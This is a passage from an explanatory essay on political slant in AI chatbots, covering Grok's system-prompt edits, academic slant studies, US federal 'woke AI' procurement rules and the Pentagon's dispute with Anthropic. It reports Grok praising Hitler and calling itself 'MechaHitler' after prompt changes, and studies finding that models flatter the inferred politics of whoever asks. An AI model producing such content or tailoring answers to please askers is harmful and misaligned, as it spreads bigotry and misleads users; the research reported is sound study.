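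Grok scored left of center in early tests. David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand who tests chatbots for political slant, gave it a quiz that sorts people into political types. According to the essay *How Chatbots became Political*, Grok's "fun mode" came out as a "Democratic Mainstay", more liberal than the median model. Musk said one of Rozado's charts exaggerated, but that xAI would move Grok "closer to politically neutral". He blamed the internet text xAI had trained it on.

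Some of the later steering was done by editing the system prompt, and the edits had very different effects. In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. It removed one kind of evidence from Grok's answers and changed nothing else. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company deleted it.

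On May 14 Grok's account on X, which replies to users who tag it, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in response to posts about baseball and television. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to the system prompt that directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. An instruction about one subject in a system prompt can affect replies about any other. xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

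The July episode followed a complaint by Musk. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence in recent years. Musk called this "objectively false" and said Grok was parroting the legacy media. By early July, Grok's published prompt included instructions to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames.

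xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims, but its apology blamed other instructions, which a software update had made active for 16 hours. One told the bot that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, so a reply to an extremist was likely to sound like one. The wording may have done harm in a second way. On the web, people often use "politically incorrect" to introduce bigotry, so a model told to be politically incorrect may produce what usually follows the phrase. That is a conjecture, and the mirror image of the one about slurs and praise of Trump that Levin offered for ChatGPT.

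Two days later, Grok named misinformation as part of the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk apologized for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The New York Times compared successive versions of Grok that year and found that the next day's version answered "low fertility rates", a favorite concern of Musk's.

xAI's edits to Grok's prompts followed Musk's objections to particular answers, which is closer to rule-writing by the small, partisan group Andreessen warned about than anything that has come to light at OpenAI. Musk's defenders could argue that the edits corrected a measured lean rather than imposing one, but that would be a good argument only if xAI had chosen a midpoint by some independent standard and tested Grok against it. Publishing the prompts counts in xAI's favor because it lets outsiders inspect one of the layers that shape an answer. Otherwise,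 xAI used the same method as Google and failed in the same way, with a deliberate instruction leading to results the company did not want. Inferring Google's real beliefs from Gemini's images of Black Nazis is as unsound as inferring xAI's from Grok's "MechaHitler" posts.

The steering of Grok did have an effect. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports on political quizzes given to seven chatbots, in which only Grok's results changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

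### Models before and after tuning

If safety tuning causes the slant, models should lean further after it than before. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 24 chatbots 11 political orientation tests, ten times each. On the Political Compass Test, which runs from −10 (left, or libertarian) to +10 (right, or authoritarian), the chatbots averaged −3.7 on economics and −4.2 on social questions. Another of the tests, the Nolan Test, classified most of them as centrist. Rozado also tested five base models, which had completed only the first, general stage of training, and they scored near the center.

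Rozado called the base-model results inconclusive, though they look like strong evidence that tuning causes the slant. The base models failed to give a usable answer 42 percent of the time, and the software that sorted their answers agreed with Rozado's own reading in only 56 percent of the cases he checked. Random answers on the Political Compass average out at the center, so a model that doesn't understand the questions can look moderate.

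Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, tried to get around this by using methods other than multiple choice. He compared the models' wording with phrases that Democrats and Republicans favor in Congress, had another model classify their policy recommendations, and measured how warmly they wrote about 290 public figures. On all three measures, the base models leaned slightly left and the chatbots leaned further left. An early Grok was the second least slanted of 20 chatbots but was still left of center.

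So the first stage of training probably contributes a mild lean, and later training usually enlarges it. This supports the critics' view of where much of the slant comes from, but it is weak evidence about motive. Rozado cautioned in 2024 that his results were not evidence that companies had deliberately injected their politics. Tuning can add a lean that nobody requested, perhaps even when the target is accuracy. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites work by Fulay and colleagues (2024), who trained reward models only to favor true statements and still found a modest lean to the left.

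### Tests with ordinary users and ordinary questions

Because few people give chatbots political quizzes, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, had the public rate chatbots' answers for slant. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who made about 180,000 ratings. Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Hall teaches, reports that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. Both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly every model leaned toward Democratic views. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that people rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

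People across parties agreed, so the result is hard to dismiss as conservative grievance. The researchers also found that asking a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant and improved users' opinion of the answers. Asked about the death penalty, one model had written only that abolition promotes fairness and respect for life, while a Google model told to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides. But the researchers warned that people may see a slant in a factual answer, so perceived slant can't be the only test.

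The Washington Post ran a simpler test in June 2026, published as "Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them." It asked six models 30 questions and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent, Grok 4.3 in 40 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7 percent. Gemini presented both sides in the other 93 percent. With 30 questions, the gap between Claude and Grok is one answer.

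The essay on LessWrong reports a replication that explains much of the headline figure. The Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level, and not to give "the essay" a title. That limit left little room for a second side, and the word "essay" may have prompted one-sided arguments. Some questions, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, also paired a mainstream view with one that few Republicans hold. The replication removed these features step by step.

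| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Some slant remained. Under stricter scoring, which also counted answers that covered both sides but favored one, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5 percent of Claude's. AI models did this scoring, with human spot checks. In normal use, then, GPT-5.5 has a real slant but is far from suppressing conservative arguments. It usually presents them and then tends to mildly favor the other side.

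Tests with other designs rank the models differently. The evaluation company Vetto had a simulated user press models over conversations of 26 to 30 messages and checked whether they stayed neutral. Grok 4.3 came first, passing 72 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most balanced model in the Post's test, came last with 30 percent. The two tests evidently measure different skills, giving both sides in one reply and staying neutral under pressure.

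### What the tests are measuring

Researchers had warned about this instability for years. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that 10 of the 12 earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had pushed models to choose an option. Several models never picked one when they were free to decline. Small changes in wording, such as asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, moved its score by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. Two models reversed their answers on roughly one proposition in three when they wrote free text instead of choosing an option, and most changes on economic questions were toward the right. However, both models stayed in the same left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every rewording of the multiple-choice test.

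In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result on a much larger scale. They tested eight open models in 300 configurations, varying the language, instructions, answer format and order of the options. Order matters a great deal because a model that always picked the first option would score as strongly authoritarian. After averaging out such effects, the researchers found that the larger models still leaned left and libertarian. The smallest model scored at the center because its answers pointed left or right no more consistently than chance.

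Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. Chatbots tend to tell people what they seem to want to hear, which is known as sycophancy, and the two suspected that models were doing this to the researchers testing them. They gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the asker gave no introduction, the models answered more like Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. That fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", but rose only to between 85 and 93 percent when the asker was introduced as a progressive Democrat. The models also behaved as if the unnamed asker leaned left, picking the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time when asked what that asker wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan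 questions.

This undermines the idea that a model presses one fixed ideology on everybody. Conservatives who mention their politics will often get conservative answers, which is a problem for anyone hoping to hear the other side. But this doesn't explain away the lean. When Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a student or a retiree, the answers moved less than a tenth as far as they did for the conservative Republican. Most people never tell a chatbot their politics, so they would probably get answers close to the default.

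### Slant, intent and the missing zero point

Grok offers the best evidence on whether a chatbot's political slant reflects its maker's intentions. Musk said in 2023 that xAI would move Grok closer to neutral, and the company controls both its training and its instructions. Yet in the Post's test, Grok still gave one-sided left-leaning answers more often than one-sided right-leaning ones. So did Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab built on "conservative principles". If models lean left even when their makers object, an average lean to the left can't by itself show that OpenAI or Google wanted one. A sharp exception to a model's usual lean is stronger evidence of intent. On transgender rights, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position that matched Musk's, and The Decoder reasonably suspected deliberate intervention. Documents are better evidence still, which is why Ceren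 Budak, quoted in University of Michigan School of Information's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, wants companies to state what values they are building in.

Whether a company should correct a slant is a separate question from whether it intended one, and correction needs a target. The center of the Political Compass is only the point where its creators' scoring balances out. Debevc and colleagues note that the test dates from 2001 and that there is no reason to think its center matches average opinion in any country today. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) instead compared models with real parties, by asking older and mostly small models to vote on thousands of motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. The models were center-left overall, but on social and cultural questions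 in the Netherlands they were close to two Christian parties and much more traditional than the Dutch progressives.

Other standards conflict even within the United States. A chatbot that followed majority opinion would support the death penalty, as most Americans have for decades, while one that gave both sides equal room would take no position. Giving both sides equal room can also produce absurd results. In the Post's test, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquering foreign territory, that it could strengthen the American economy, and the scoring counted this as balance. A model that follows expert opinion on tariffs will sound more left-wing than it would have 15 years ago, because the Republican Party has changed its position. In *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall wrote that until there are better tools for defining and measuring bias, technology executives are in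 effect left to choose the ideological direction of their models.

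## 2025 to 2026: "woke AI" in US government policy and the companies' neutrality rules

Researchers had not agreed on what a politically neutral chatbot would look like when the US government began asking for one. In January 2025, days after returning to office, Donald Trump signed an order calling for AI systems free from ideological bias. On February 11, Vice President JD Vance promised an international AI summit in Paris that American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). In the same speech, he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

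Vance argued against both safety regulation and censorship in the same speech, as Marc Andreessen had in his manifesto. Vance's main example of censorship was the European Union's law on social media content. He argued that protecting a child from a predator online was very different from stopping an adult from reading "an opinion that the government thinks is misinformation." On that view, officials should not decide which opinions are too wrong for adults to hear. The administration's own rules for chatbots, issued five months later, are in tension with this view.

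### What the order forbids

Trump signed the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23. It covers only language models that federal agencies buy and advises the government to be "hesitant" about regulating models sold to anyone else. Two of its three examples are the familiar cases of an image generator that altered Vikings and Founding Fathers and a chatbot that advised against misgendering anyone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The third is a model that refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races.

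Agencies may buy only models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and scientific inquiry, and state uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

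The exception is broad. If an official asks for a speech defending tariffs, the model may write a one-sided speech, because the official supplied the judgment. A company could also give its model a political outlook and publish the instructions that produce it. Under the order, the White House budget office must let vendors meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing material such as system prompts, specifications and test results. The ban is therefore aimed mainly at hidden slant, which is hard to reconcile with the sentence before it in the order, which requires neutrality whether or not the slant is disclosed.

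The word "intentionally" narrows the ban further. Most of the slant researchers have measured seems to come from training text and raters' preferences, and a company that never asked for that slant has not encoded it intentionally. The ban fits Google's decision to vary the people in Gemini's pictures and fits xAI's edits to Grok's instructions at least as well.

The order's account of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that a model should not incorporate. People disagree about both, but researchers also study them. A model asked whether banks discriminate against Black applicants has to report the evidence to satisfy the order's truth-seeking principle, and a hostile official could call the same answer a breach of its ideological neutrality principle. The order names no right-wing dogma as an example.

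Vance could reply that the government does not stop anyone from hearing an opinion by choosing what to buy. That distinction is fair, and a public agency has good reason not to use a partisan model to answer citizens' questions. But companies sell much the same models to the government and the public, and maintaining a separate version for the government costs money, so a purchasing rule can change what private users get.

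### From the order to the contract

That December, the budget office's director, Russell Vought, issued instructions for carrying out the order. His memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), told agencies to write the two principles into every new contract for a language model and to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. Vendors must provide at least their acceptable use policy, a summary of how they built and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for information about system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. Vought set no passing score for neutrality and left agencies and vendors to measure it. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It expires after two years unless the budget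 office extends it.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil-society group, argued that these rules were too weak. Her *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) objected that vendors would assess their own compliance and that agencies had to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most of the big AI companies already had contracts. Her main example was Grok. A coalition including her group had told the budget office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its posts about "white genocide" and its apparent questioning of the Holocaust's death toll. The Pentagon still offered Grok on a platform open to more than three million people. The exemption for national security systems and the age of xAI's contract may make this lawful, but offering Grok still weakens the government's claim to be enforcing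 neutrality rather than opposing one kind of slant.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, then drafted a standard clause in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeated both principles but left out the order's exception, so a company that gave its model a point of view could no longer rely on having disclosed it. The draft also gave the government a license to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing work because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA would not make vendors retrain a model to comply, so a model could keep refusals it learned in training but not those imposed by a company's usage rules.

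GSA published a revised proposal in June. The lawyers Ryan Letson, Amy Fuentes and Anne Delmare noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026) that the revision kept the rule against refusals but limited the license to the work in the contract. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the version that became binding on October 19 differs much more from the drafts in its treatment of neutrality.

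| | March draft | June proposal | Binding from October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | Commercial efforts to follow both principles | No partisan judgments through training data, fine-tuning, system prompts or other settings | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy, objectivity and admitting uncertainty |
| Government tests for "unsolicited ideological content" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
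| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs | "Reasonable" costs | Capped, percentage left blank | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

Companies had objected mainly that they could not deliver what GSA asked for. Many contractors resell or build on another company's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, wrote that such firms "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". According to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026), Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defense contracts, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for everything another company's "probabilistic" system does, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. These firms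 would benefit from lighter duties, but the evidence on slant supports their objection. A model's slant can change with the wording of a question, and a reseller controls neither the training nor most of the wording.

Civil-liberties groups worried more about how officials might use the rule. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, agreed that the government should test models for bias but said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared that an agency could declare some view "ideological" and drop the vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause left less, but still some, room for "political weaponization". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah" and took it as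 a sign of how unworkable they had been. GSA said it had listened to comments and made the duties clearer.

Under both drafts, the government could keep its test questions and methods secret, which strengthens McSherry's worry. Secrecy has a technical justification, since companies can train a model to pass a test they have seen. But a vendor might then lose business for failing a political test that nobody outside the government can examine. The binding clause no longer lists the "unbiased AI principles", but it still lets officials ask for documents tied to them. It also requires contractors to report within seven days any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails, so officials do not treat all safety tuning as censorship.

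On October 20 the Pentagon issued its own guidance in a memo by the procurement official John Tenaglia. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory. He supplied standard contract language and let each part of the department adapt it to the risk of a particular purchase. By then the Pentagon had spent most of the year fighting one AI company over a different meaning of "woke".

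### When "woke" came to mean the terms of use

In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, told his department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" that made their answers less truthful. He also told it to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military uses. In a speech that month, he said the department's AI would not be "woke" and that he would reject models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

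Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had such policies. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 24 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told federal agencies to stop using its products.

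Neither limit concerned what Claude says about race, sex or elections. A company could train a model to argue every conservative position and still forbid its use in weapons that choose their own targets. Trump and Hegseth were applying "woke", a word for slanted answers, to a contract clause. The connection between the two is Andreessen's 2023 complaint that a few unelected people at AI companies were deciding for everyone else.

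The Pentagon argued that the law already governs what soldiers may do, and that elected officials and courts should interpret it. It also argued that a private supplier with a veto might use it during an operation. The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy scattered records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI can assemble them into a picture of almost anyone's life.

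If the department wanted neither use, the two sides had little practical disagreement and were fighting over who had the authority to rule those uses out. The Pentagon has the stronger argument that a company should not run military policy. That is a reason to buy from another company, which the government is free to do, but it doesn't by itself explain why Hegseth went further and, on March 3, declared Claude "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The designation also affected contractors that used Claude in their work for the department.

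Hegseth relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In California, a federal judge temporarily blocked one designation in March, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech, and the court ruled for Anthropic on August 27. In Washington, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 against the company on September 25, finding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a security risk under a 2018 procurement law. The rulings may differ partly because the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 law covers the same conduct by "any person".

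Supporters of the Pentagon welcomed the September decision. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on a conservative legal blog, read it as confirming that the military need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", and that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. On November 20 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to the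 rehearing, because the court had reversed decisions favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The panel's decision was about security and the secretary's powers, so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic's limits were wise, let alone whether they were "woke". It matters for the censorship charge because critics of AI companies had warned that governments would punish firms whose models or rules they disliked, and the clearest case so far came from an administration that had promised to end that kind of pressure.

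### What the companies changed

The companies had begun to loosen their rules before the government required anything. OpenAI released its revised Model Spec on February 12, 2025, the day after Vance's speech, so the company must have written it before the speech. It commits OpenAI to "intellectual freedom". On contested questions, its models should present the main perspectives fairly and not steer the user toward one. They may still refuse to give detailed help with serious harm, such as building a bomb.

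When Meta released its Llama 4 models that April, it wrote that all leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and it blamed the text available on the internet. Meta said Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of questions on such topics, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3. It also said Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean about half as often as Llama 3.3, at a rate comparable to Grok's, though Grok is a questionable benchmark for balance. Outsiders could not check these figures because Meta did not release the questions.

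OpenAI gave more detail in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published in October 2025. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with versions ranging from neutral to heavily loaded in either direction. Another model scored the answers for five faults:

- presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- dismissing the user's view
- adding heat to the user's political language
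- refusing to engage without good reason

GPT-5 scored about 30 percent better than OpenAI's earlier models. All of the models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotional ones. Heavily loaded liberal prompts made their answers less balanced than heavily loaded conservative prompts did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any political bias. At the 2.5 billion prompts a day the company had reported that summer, 0.01 percent would be 250,000 answers a day. The estimate doesn't give the share of political answers that are biased, which could be much higher because most people ask ChatGPT about other things, such as homework, code or cooking.

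### One pair of prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used a version of the method Nate Hochman had tried in National Review, with 1,350 pairs of prompts instead of a handful. Each pair sets the same task from opposite political sides. A grading model compares the two answers for even-handedness and checks whether each one acknowledges opposing views and whether it refuses the task.

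In a hypothetical pair of prompts, one asks for a persuasive essay in favor of requiring photo ID to vote, and the other asks for an essay against it. The model writes four solid paragraphs for each, but opens the essay in favor with a warning that such laws may keep eligible people from voting. The essay against has no matching warning about fraud or public trust. The model would pass a test that counted only refusals, because it wrote both essays. It gets half marks for acknowledging the other side, because one of the two essays does so. It should fail on even-handedness, because only one essay came with a warning.

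Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 did slightly better, at 97 and 96 percent, while GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic is unlikely to have rigged the test, since two competitors came out on top, and it published its prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the work. Llama 4's low score also shows that Meta's own figures had done little to settle how even-handed the model was. In an October 2026 post about the midterm elections, Anthropic reported a score of 99 percent.

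A score of 95 percent on 1,350 pairs still means that about 68 pairs failed, and the overall score doesn't show whether those failures mostly hurt one side. A difference of a few points near the top also means little, because Anthropic's grader, itself a Claude model, agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of the pairs in a check, and human raters agreed with one another on only 85 percent.

A company that tests its own model also chooses the topics, decides what counts as an opposite view and can train the model to score well. Anthropic has said that it trains Claude for even-handedness. Companies now have more incentive to score well, because Vought's memo lets agencies request the results of bias tests and gives prompt pairs as an example of such tests. Equal treatment also isn't always right. If one prompt in a pair rests on a false claim, a model that argues both sides equally well violates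 the order's other principle, truth-seeking.

Paired prompts also differ from ordinary use because they test whether a model will help each side when asked, while a user with a plain question about immigration sees only one answer. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still lean when nobody has told it which side to take. That is how Claude could do so well on paired prompts and still lean left in the Washington Post's test, which asked questions without assigning a side.
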